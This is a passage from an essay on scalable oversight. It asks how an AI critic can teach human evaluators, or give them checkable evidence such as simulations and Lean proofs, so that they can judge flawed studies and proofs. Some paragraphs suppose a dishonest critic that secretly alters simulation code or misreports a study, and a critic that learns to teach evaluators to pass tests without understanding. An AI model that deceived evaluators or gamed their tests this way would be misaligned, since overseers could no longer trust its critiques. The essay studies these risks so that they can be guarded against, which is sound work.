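One possible reason is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. An evaluator who knows that immortal time bias makes winners seem to live longer may likewise think they know how it does so. Asking them to explain, step by step, how an early death affects each group's average would show whether they do.

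An evaluator's loss of confidence after such an attempt is less informative than it seems. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing made people report knowing less about others as well. After struggling to explain zippers, for example, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. Two of the experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing. If failing to explain makes people humbler in general, a lower rating does not show that they have found a particular gap, and developers would learn more from the explanation itself.

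Choosing well-educated evaluators may not solve the problem. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study but not everyday ones. Fast learners may not judge themselves more accurately either. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors* reports a meta-analysis of 2,406 people in which better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember. They were often too pessimistic, and an evaluator with the same bias would discard sound judgments.

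### Feeling that one has learned

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned university physics students to either a lecture by an experienced and highly rated instructor or a class that kept them actively engaged. Both groups received the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. The researchers repeated the experiment the next semester and got the same result, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

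Deslauriers and colleagues think students mistook the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. *The Relation Between Perceived Mental Effort, Monitoring Judgments, and Learning Outcomes* (2024) supports this. It reports that people who feel they are working harder judge that they have learned less, although effort is only indirectly related to how much they have learned.

This pattern does not always hold. Medical students in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures, perhaps because they had more experience of judging their own learning. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), people whose AI tutor used Socratic feedback also rated their own learning about half a standard deviation higher than people who only received explanations.

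In TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and colleagues advise teachers to tell students that their struggle is a sign of deep learning. This is good advice in a physics course, where the teacher is right about the physics. An AI critic that told evaluators the same thing could mislead them, because they may be struggling with an argument that makes no sense.

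### What AI explanations do to people's self-assessment

Several recent experiments found that AI can make people think they understand more than they do. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), 85 people did two learning tasks with different versions of an AI assistant. People who used a standard chatbot reported high understanding but learned the least. Those who received guided hints learned the most. People judged their own understanding most accurately when the assistant offered "future-self explanations", though this version also required more mental effort.

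*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* found that students became more confident after using ChatGPT, even when some of its advice was wrong. Students randomly assigned to a reflection step accepted less of the wrong advice.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that people struggle to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. But it also cites evidence that explanations can improve people's self-assessment when they show how a model's reasoning differs from the person's own. A critic could therefore ask the evaluator to judge the study first, then point to the step where their reasoning differs from its own.

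Researchers often measure only whether people feel they have understood. For instance, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised people's perceived understanding of technical charts by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust by 0.26. Such ratings can't establish whether people actually understood the charts better. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* reviewed 56 studies published since ChatGPT appeared and found only one that compared learners' judgments with their performance. That study tested a diagnostic feedback system rather than generative AI.

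People may even give higher ratings to explanations that leave them worse at noticing wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people said which explanations had helped them understand how an AI reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the researchers had generated separately to support the answer. The better a type of explanation was at convincing people, the worse they were at noticing wrong answers. However, people trusted the AI less when they found its written reasoning unhelpful, and most of its answers in those cases were wrong, so the feeling of not having understood was of some use.

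### A false lesson that felt just as clear

People can feel as sure that they have understood a false explanation as a true one. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed 149 trainee primary school teachers one of two videos about force. Both videos lasted just over two minutes and had the same narrator, drawings and examples. The correct video explained that a golf ball slows down because friction acts on it. The false one presented the common misconception that the ball stops when it has used up the force stored inside it.

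The researchers tested everyone before and after with nine multiple-choice questions. Each question had two answers that fit the physics and two that fit the misconception, so it gave two separate scores, each from 0 to 1.

| Video | Physics score, before and after | Misconception score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.45 → 0.63 | 0.33 → 0.35 |
| False | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.34 → 0.65 |

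Both groups felt that they had understood the topic. On a scale from 1 (strongest belief that they had understood) to 5 (weakest), the average was 1.66 after the false video and 1.71 after the correct one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The viewers had little background in physics, and the misconception matches everyday experience, so other false lessons may be less convincing. But an evaluator facing a deep flaw is also a beginner on the point in question. Asking "Did you understand the critique?" would not have revealed which group had been misled.

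### What makes people better judges of their understanding

Across 28 comparisons with 2,236 participants, various ways of giving people better clues about their own understanding improved metacomprehension accuracy by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. The average correlation was 0.14 for people without help and 0.41 for people with it. If we treat these correlations as gammas, people ranked 57% of pairs correctly without help and about 70% with it.

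| Method | Comparisons | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what kind of test to expect, with sample questions | 3 | 0.84 | 0.40 to 1.27 |
| Completing a diagram after a delay | 2 | 0.72 | 0.22 to 1.21 |
| Writing a summary after a delay | 6 | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.77 |
| Drawing a map of the concepts | 2 | 0.47 | −0.08 to 1.03 |
| Listing keywords after a delay | 7 | 0.34 | 0.08 to 0.61 |
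| Explaining the text to oneself while reading | 2 | 0.34 | −0.20 to 0.89 |
| Reading the text twice | 6 | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.61 |

The differences between the methods may be due to chance, since some are based on only two or three comparisons. The two experiments on self-explanation also had conflicting results, perhaps because explaining while reading overloaded some people.

The delay matters because people quickly forget a text's wording and details. Someone who writes a summary straight after reading can copy phrases from memory and conclude that they have understood. If they wait a little, they have to reconstruct the argument, and they notice if they can't. Thinking about the text, reading somebody else's keywords and studying a finished concept map did not help. An AI critic should therefore not write the summary for the evaluator. The evaluator could close the critique, do something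 else for ten minutes, and then write down why the flaw makes the study's comparison unfair.

Teaching the point to someone else may help too. In a 2013 experiment, Fukaya found that people judged their understanding more accurately after generating an explanation, but not when they only expected to give one.

Sample questions show people what understanding requires. Readers often assume they will be tested on details, and judge their understanding by how many they remember. When researchers told readers they would have to draw inferences, and gave them questions of that kind about practice texts, the readers used a better standard. An evaluator could be asked, for example, whether a study with a different starting date would have the same flaw.

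These methods improved understanding itself by only 0.13 standard deviations on average. They mostly help an evaluator decide whether to answer "I can't tell", and even with a correlation of 0.41, the evaluator would still make many mistakes. A developer would do better to test the evaluator's understanding.

### A test for an evaluator who has just been taught

Suppose a critic has taught an evaluator about immortal time bias using the Oscar study. The developer then gives the evaluator two new studies.

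1. Researchers follow patients from the day they leave hospital after a heart attack. They compare patients who ever collected a prescription for a new drug with patients who never did.

2. Researchers start following the same kind of patients 30 days after they leave hospital. They include only those alive on that day and compare those who have already collected the drug with those who have not. Patients stay in the same group from then on.

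The first study has the flaw, because patients who die in the first week have little chance to collect the drug. The second study avoids it, because everyone in both groups has survived for 30 days and the researchers count only what happens afterwards. The second study may still have other problems. For example, healthier patients may be more likely to collect a prescription. The developer should therefore ask only about immortal time.

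Next, the evaluator reads a critique of the second study.

> The comparison is biased in favour of the drug. Patients had to survive for 30 days to enter the study, so nobody in the drug group could have died during that time, but the study still counts those days as survival on the drug.

This critique is false, though it uses the same terms as the true lesson. The other group was just as certain to survive those 30 days, and the study does not count those days for anyone.

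| Evaluator | Study 1 | Study 2 | False critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the idea and can use it against the critic | Flawed | Not flawed | Rejects |
| Understands the idea but gives way to the critic | Flawed | Not flawed | Accepts |
| Has learned to suspect any study of survival | Flawed | Flawed | Accepts |
| Has learned nothing and sees no problem anywhere | Not flawed | Not flawed | Rejects |

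The last evaluator gets two of the three answers right, so a total score would be misleading. Someone guessing would also get all three right one time in eight. The test therefore needs several items of each kind, including true critiques in the same style, so that an evaluator can't score well by rejecting everything.

Predicting an AI system's decisions in new cases is a demanding test of understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of a system's behaviour and felt they understood it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

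The developer can use the same test to measure whether evaluators know how well they have understood. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) asked students how many questions they thought they had answered correctly, and how many they thought they would have answered correctly under the opposite condition. Evaluators could likewise estimate their scores with and without the lesson, and the developer could compare these estimates with the actual scores of taught and untaught groups.

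### How much an evaluator's acceptance is worth

Suppose the developer initially gives a critic's claim a 50% chance of being true. If an evaluator accepts the claim, how much the developer should change that estimate depends on how often the evaluator accepts true critiques and how often they accept false ones. The table compares a weak lesson with a good one, using 100 true critiques and 100 false ones.

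| | After a weak lesson | After a good lesson |
|---|---|---|
| True critiques accepted | 90 | 90 |
| False critiques accepted | 70 | 20 |
| Likelihood ratio of an acceptance | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Accepted critiques that are true | 90 of 160 (56%) | 90 of 110 (82%) |
| Rejected critiques that are false | 30 of 40 (75%) | 80 of 90 (89%) |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evaluator is to accept a critique if it is true than if it is false:

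likelihood ratio = P(accepts, if the critique is true) / P(accepts, if the critique is false)

Multiplying the odds before the evaluation by this ratio gives the odds after it. Even odds become 1.3 to 1 (56%) after the weak lesson and 4.5 to 1 (82%) after the good one.

Both evaluators accept 90% of true critiques, so testing them only on real flaws would not distinguish them. The starting odds also matter. If only one critique in ten were true, an acceptance after the good lesson would raise the probability from 10% to about 33%. A second evaluator's acceptance would raise it further, but by less than the ratio implies if the same lesson had misled both evaluators.

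In practice, the ratio of the rate at which people accept correct answers to the rate at which they accept wrong ones can be low. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI. Those who read a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. They therefore accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, which makes the ratio at least 1.7. Those who saw the AI's answer without an explanation agreed with 62.5% of the correct answers and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. They may have accepted as many as 72.5% of the wrong answers, which would put their ratio below 1.

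In this case, the explanations that people felt they understood best also made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the questions tested reasoning about a short text, so people could check much of an explanation without specialist knowledge.

The same arithmetic shows how much it helps when evaluators know whether they have understood. Suppose half of all evaluators understand a lesson and accept 90% of true critiques and 20% of false ones, while the other half defer to the critic and accept 90% of both. Overall, evaluators accept 55% of false critiques, and an acceptance raises the probability that a critique is true from 50% to 62%. If everyone who had not understood said so, the developer could ignore them, and an acceptance would raise the probability to 82%. But if evaluators judged their own understanding correctly only 62% of the time, ignoring those who said they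 had not understood would raise it to just 66%.

### Rewarding the critic for what the evaluator learns

A developer could use these tests to train the critic. Rewarding it each time evaluators accept a critique would favour the weak lesson in the table over the good one. The developer could instead reward the share of true critiques that evaluators accept minus the share of false ones they accept. The weak lesson would then earn 20 points and the good one 70.

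This reward also removes the benefit of being persuasive whether right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, but that reliance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. Those explanations would have helped a critic rewarded for agreement, but not one rewarded for the difference between agreement when it is right and agreement when it is wrong.

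To avoid crediting the critic with what evaluators already knew, the developer could subtract the score of a group that read only a pointer to the flaw. The test items should be new to both the critic and the evaluator.

Training with human students would be slow. If 20 people each spent half an hour on a lesson and its test, 1,000 lessons would take 10,000 person-hours. A model could play the student for most of the training, but the model might learn from explanations that don't help people. In the circuit experiment by Ai and colleagues, models acting as judges preferred machine-written explanations that had taught people nothing extra. So developers would need to test a sample of lessons on people throughout training.

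### Teaching to the test

A critic trained on evaluators' test results may learn to help them pass without understanding the idea. If every sound study in the test begins 30 days after an event, the critic could teach evaluators to look for a 30-day delay. They would pass, and then approve a flawed study that mentioned one. Varying the items makes this harder. For example, the test could include a flawed study that starts on day 30 but sorts patients by whether they ever take the drug. Separate people should write the final test, using kinds of cases that never appeared in training.

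An evaluator who passes the test would still have to check the disputed study's methods, because a critic could teach immortal time bias correctly and then misreport when the study began following its patients.

Someone who knows the right answers also has to write and mark the items. In Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's study, the correct video raised scores by 0.18 and the false one by 0.02 when answers were marked according to the physics. When they were marked according to the misconception, the false video raised scores by 0.31. A developer who let each video's maker write the answer key would have concluded that the false video taught more.

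For immortal time bias, epidemiologists can write the test items, and the developer can then use them with thousands of evaluators who have no contact with an epidemiologist. If a flaw depends on an idea that only the critic understands, no person can write a sound study that differs from the flawed one only in lacking the flaw, or be sure that a critique meant to be false really is. Asking a second model to write the items would help only if the developer had reason to trust that model.

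## Checkable evidence in place of understanding

An evaluator who can't learn why something is a flaw may still be able to test its consequences. If a critic reports that a booking program mishandles leap years, the evaluator can confirm the claim by entering 29 February 2028 and watching the program fail, without knowing anything about its code. If the critic is wrong, the booking will go through.

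The evaluator still has to know that 2028 has a 29 February. All evidence requires some understanding like this, and the amount depends partly on the kind of evidence.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What the evaluator can observe | What the evaluator must still understand |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | A general claim fails in one case | What the claim says, and whether it covers that case |
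| Failing test | A program gives a certain output for a certain input | What the output should be, and whether that input can occur in real use |
| Simulation | A method gives a wrong answer about an invented world | Whether the study used that method, and whether the real world is similar enough |
| Computer-checked proof | A checker accepts every step | Whether the formal statement means what people say it means, and what the proof assumes |

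The Jacobian conjecture says roughly that a function made of polynomials is reversible if it stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a function of three variables whose factor is −2 everywhere but which sends several points to the same place, so it isn't reversible. The function fits in one social media post, and other mathematicians verified it easily, according to Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*. An evaluator can have software calculate the factor and can work out by hand where two of the points go. They need to know what the conjecture says, but not how anyone found the function. They also have to notice that the function has three variables, because the conjecture is still open for two.

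People can agree on a calculation and still disagree about whether it refutes a claim. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, recall Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, corners − edges + faces = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a cube-shaped cavity sealed inside has twice as many of each, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Anyone can count these, but the hollow cube refutes the formula only if it belongs to the class of solids that Euler meant. Mathematicians took another hundred years to define that class rigorously.

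A failing test raises a similar question. For the program that can refund a customer twice, a test could delay the payment company's reply by three seconds and the database copy by five. The evaluator would see two refunds without combining seven facts in their head. But if the real copy is never more than a second out of date, the test has created a situation that cannot occur. The evaluator only needs to find out whether both delays happen in practice, which the company's records may show.

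### Simulating the Oscar study

A critic could give the lay evaluator of the Oscar study a short program instead of a lesson. The program creates 6,000 actors and fixes their ages at death before it awards any prizes, with 1,000 dying at each of the ages 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95. At 40, 60 and 80, each living actor who has not yet won has a one in ten chance of a prize. Winning has no effect on when anyone dies. On average, the program gives these results:

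| Age at death | Winners | Actors who never won |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 900 |
| 55 | 100 | 900 |
| 65 | 190 | 810 |
| 75 | 190 | 810 |
| 85 | 271 | 729 |
| 95 | 271 | 729 |
| Average | 76.1 | 68.6 |

The 2001 study's method, when applied here, shows winners living 7.5 years longer, varying by about half a year between runs, even though the prizes had no effect. The evaluator can conclude that the method can show an advantage where none exists, even if they never understand why.

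They can't conclude that real winners gain nothing, or that the method exaggerated the real gap by 7.5 years. Nearly half of the invented winners get their prize at 60 or 80, while 80% of real winners had one by 49. Sylvestre and colleagues used a more realistic simulation and estimated the artefact at 1.7 years. If the program awards every prize at 40, before anyone has died, the gap disappears.

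The same program can show that a critic is wrong. An evaluator who has half-learned the lesson may object even to a study that starts on the day of the win and compares the winner with other living actors. Applied to the 6,000 actors, this method gives:

| Age at the award | New winners | Living actors still without a prize | Further years lived by new winners | Further years lived by the others |
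|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 600 | 5,400 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | 360 | 3,240 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 162 | 1,458 | 10 | 10 |

The method correctly finds no advantage, so the evaluator has good reason to reject the objection. The simulation is more useful here than an explanation the evaluator only partly understands.

It is less useful against the mistaken objection about winners' money. Suppose the critic changes the program so that money from winning adds two years to each winner's life, and awards every prize at 40. The original method then finds an advantage of two years. That is the right answer, because the study asked whether success lengthens life, and in this invented world it does. An evaluator who doesn't know what the study asked could mistake the result for proof of a flaw.

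A simulation can also replace a longer lesson. The flaw in the 2006 reanalysis, that healthy actors get more chances to win, took a chain of three ideas to explain. Suppose the program gives actors who will live past 70 a 20% chance of winning at 40, and the others a 10% chance. Measured from the award, winners then live another 35 years on average and non-winners 29, although the prize still has no effect. The evaluator can see that starting from the win does not guarantee a fair comparison. They still have to decide whether healthy actors really get more chances to win, but they can look into that without knowing any statistics.

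A dishonest critic could secretly add a line of code that makes winners live longer. An evaluator who can't read code could ask another programmer to write a program from the description above, then compare the results. They could also play the game with dice, but they would need a few hundred actors to distinguish the gap from chance.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

A computer-checked proof can give people evidence that a theorem is true with almost no understanding of why. The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeta function, which is closely connected to the prime numbers, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at inputs whose real part is exactly 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof, made with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran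 to more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at 50 pages a day would take nearly 14 years.

Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another did so in just over three minutes.

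In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new results by how "digested" they were, with this proof last. The first was a proof about the equations of fluid flow that exists both in Lean and in a form people can read.

A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. Torres notes that several people had used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours.

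### What a person still has to check

Buzzard (2026), in *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, lists four questions to ask about Lean code written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel, the small program that checks each step?

Computers do most of the checking for the last three, though an ordinary machine isn't always enough. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

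Code compiles even with "sorry" in place of a proof, so successful compilation doesn't show that a theorem has been proved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of a model's 44 compiled proofs for this reason. Software can list everything a proof assumes, so an evaluator only needs to know which assumptions are acceptable.

A person has to answer the first question. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says there are no natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, for which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right, because the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

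Lean would have caught this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. For example, a version that covered only exponents divisible by 4 would be fairly easy to prove, as Fermat proved that case. The evaluator should therefore look for conditions that make the theorem easier to prove than the intended one.

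Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line, which specialists have read carefully. Alpöge's release also proves related theorems about a larger family of functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that two of these theorems must be stated with "greater than zero" rather than "at least zero", because some of the functions have zeros on the boundary. A reader who doesn't know about those zeros could not say why the difference matters.

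Other statements are far longer. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand its statement, a reader has to work through about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that the code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

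Those questions matter for the 722 papers on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three came with Lean code. Around 45% of the papers included Lean code, but in about 38 of the 290 cases Buzzard counted, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered everything, and Buzzard had no reason to think the papers would fail the remaining checks.

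Lean code may also cover only part of a larger claim. OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture includes a Lean proof that one exotic sphere exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accompanying papers also argue that infinitely many exist.

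Even when the formal statement is right, the code may not support the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. If a critic claims that a step in the written proof is wrong, the Lean proof cannot show whether the critic is right.

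### The objection to the Connes disproof

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture concerns groups, which are collections of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the rotations of a cube. According to the conjecture, a group with two properties, ICC and property (T), is completely determined by a certain algebra built from it. Disproving it requires two different groups that have both properties and the same algebra. OpenAI's model constructed such groups and proved the result in 37,000 lines of Lean.

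J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas objected the next day that one of the groups has neither property. A Chinese news report, 梦晨's *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (2026), describes the argument. In a group with the ICC property, only the identity commutes with every element. According to Nielsen, this group contains other elements that do so, and the code proves ICC for a transformed version of the group that leaves them out. If Nielsen is right, every step of the proof could be valid and the theorem would still be about the wrong group.

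Nielsen wrote the objections in Lean too, and they also compiled. In the abstract of the paper, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on social media in September, Nielsen concludes, "The conjecture remains open." An evaluator who trusted any claim with a Lean proof would have had to accept both sides. But Lean cannot prove that a group both has and lacks the same property unless Lean is inconsistent. If both proofs are valid, they must concern different groups or define the properties differently, and someone has to read the definitions to find out which.

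The conclusion that the conjecture remains open turned out to be wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki report that a mathematician named Zhou, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, independently constructed two groups that refute the conjecture. The conjecture would therefore be false even if OpenAI's proof had failed. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* lists it as disproved and credits OpenAI.

Zhou's result does not settle the narrower objection to OpenAI's code, because Zhou did not check OpenAI's construction and proved less than OpenAI did. Zhou gave one pair of groups, while OpenAI gave an infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki collected only one assessment of OpenAI's Connes proof, according to which the main construction is sound. Nielsen also left a gap in the objection, because the objection depends on how two parts of the code fit together. The evidence favours OpenAI on this point too, but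 it is weaker than the evidence that the conjecture is false.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that a person needs to read only 0.263% of the Lean code for all ten results to check the statements. But judging whether the lines about Connes's conjecture mean what Connes meant requires a specialist in von Neumann algebras who also reads Lean fluently. According to OpenAI's own records, no human expert had done this for the release.

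### Whether unread proofs add to knowledge

DeMillo and Lipton argue that proofs like these add little to knowledge. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. They now apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. They write that a computer-checked proof that nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified". It gives a student no technique to use on another problem, and hundreds of such papers take up the time of the people who could judge them.

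They also doubt that the proof checker's yes-or-no result is reliable. A person still has to check the definitions, as the Connes dispute shows, and the proof checker is software that could contain bugs. They cite a 2026 case in which Lean's kernel accepted an invalid AI-generated disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a puzzle about whole numbers. An independent checker also missed the error.

Checkers have improved since then. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes building a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That checker was one of those that accepted the Riemann proof. Breitner acknowledges that people found unusually many bugs in Lean and other checkers in 2026, but had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one unprompted. People must still trust compilers and hardware, as DeMillo and Lipton stress. Running several checkers, written in different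 languages, on different machines makes it less likely that one hidden fault caused them all to accept a false proof.

DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal checkers would never verify truly interesting theorems. The Riemann proof refutes this.

Their point about usefulness is stronger, but people can still come to understand a proof that no one has read yet. After OpenAI's counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, nine mathematicians published a short version that people can follow. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, also traces the counterexample's main ideas to earlier work by people. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, other mathematicians have already used the method behind one of the August results to construct new examples.

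In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that AI could make proofs easier to understand by compressing them. If the same pattern of reasoning appears a thousand times, a program could define it once and refer to it by name. This may help, but a shorter proof isn't always easier to follow. The engineer's one-sentence critique of the refund program was much shorter than the list of seven facts, but it was useless to a beginner.

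In *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), researchers who build mathematical models of physical systems argue that Lean frees reviewers from checking each line of a proof, so they can do the more valuable work of judging whether the result matters and whether the proof is insightful.

A reliable yes or no is enough for an evaluator who only has to decide whether a critic is right. DeMillo and Lipton's objection matters more over time, because an evaluator who has accepted a hundred computer-checked results may be no better prepared to judge the next one.

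### Comparing evidence with teaching

| | Checkable evidence | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for the evaluator | Often minutes, if the claim is easy to understand | About an hour for four new ideas, and years for some subjects |
| Cost for the critic | From one line for a counterexample to millions for a proof | A lesson that suits the evaluator |
| Who can use it | People who understand the claim and can run the test or trust someone else to run it | People who can learn the missing ideas in the time available |
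| Suitable flaws | Those with a consequence that someone can calculate or observe | Any that people can learn to recognise |
| Use for later flaws | Usually little, unless the same test applies | Often considerable, if the same idea comes up again |

Checkable evidence works better than teaching when an evaluator will meet a flaw only once, or when the lesson would take months. Teaching is more worthwhile when the same kind of flaw keeps coming up. Someone who understands immortal time bias can look for it in any medical study, while someone who has only seen the Oscar simulation needs a new program for each study design.

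When a critic teaches a new idea, the evaluator can use a simulation to check some of their exercise answers, so they do not rely on the critic alone. For example, the critic could ask the evaluator to predict what happens to the gap if every prize goes to a 40-year-old, and the evaluator could then run the program. Seeing a prediction fail can also change a confident person's mind, as it did for Erdős with the Monty Hall problem.

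### Flaws without a decisive test

Many important flaws have no counterexample. Suppose a model proposes a five-year study of whether a certain diet slows a disease, and the critic objects that the study is not worth doing because doctors would give patients the same advice whatever it found. The researchers could carry out the study, but the critique is meant to help them decide whether it is worthwhile before they spend five years on it. The critic can offer evidence for parts of its argument, such as medical guidelines that already recommend the diet, or a simulation in which a study of this size usually misses an effect as small as the one expected. The evaluator still has to weigh this evidence against the chance of learning something unexpected, which takes knowledge of medicine and of how research goes.

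Disagreements about values are even harder to settle with checkable evidence. Suppose a hospital gives scarce ventilators to the patients expected to gain the most years of life, and a critic objects that this rule is unfair to disabled people. A simulation could show how often the rule denies ventilators to disabled patients, but not whether that is unfair. The critic can present moral arguments, though an evaluator who has never considered them may need to learn a good deal before judging them. Even then, no result would force a critic with the wrong values to back down.

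Even in mathematics, a critic may have no decisive evidence that an argument has a gap. If the theorem is true, it has no counterexample. A failure to write the disputed step in Lean would not settle whether the gap exists, as the abc dispute shows.

### How much is left to teach

These cases suggest that evidence usually reduces how much a critic has to teach but doesn't remove the need for understanding. The size of the reduction varies widely.

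| Claim | What following the reasoning requires | What judging the evidence requires |
|---|---|---|
| The refund program can pay twice | Combining seven facts | Knowing whether two delays occur in practice |
| The 2006 Oscar reanalysis still favours winners | Learning a chain of three ideas | Deciding whether healthy actors get more chances to win |
| Fermat's Last Theorem is true | Years of advanced mathematics | School algebra, and knowing how Lean treats zero |
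| Connes's conjecture is false | Specialist knowledge of groups and their algebras | Much of the same knowledge |
| The ventilator rule is unfair | Understanding the moral arguments | Understanding the same arguments |

For some claims, evaluators can interpret the evidence using what they already know, so the critic doesn't need to teach them anything. For example, nearly everyone knows that a booking program should accept 29 February in a leap year. Evaluators still need that understanding to interpret a test of whether the program accepts the date.

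Evidence can also give people more to learn. A mathematician who could check a half-page proof by reading it would have to learn some Lean to judge the formal version. AI can translate the code into English, but the mathematician would then have to trust the translation.

Checkable evidence saves people the most learning when a claim is much easier to understand than to prove. For example, a teenager can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, but few mathematicians have followed a full proof. The formal statement of Connes's conjecture is also much shorter than the proof, but anyone qualified to check that the statement captures the conjecture already has much of the training needed to read the proof.
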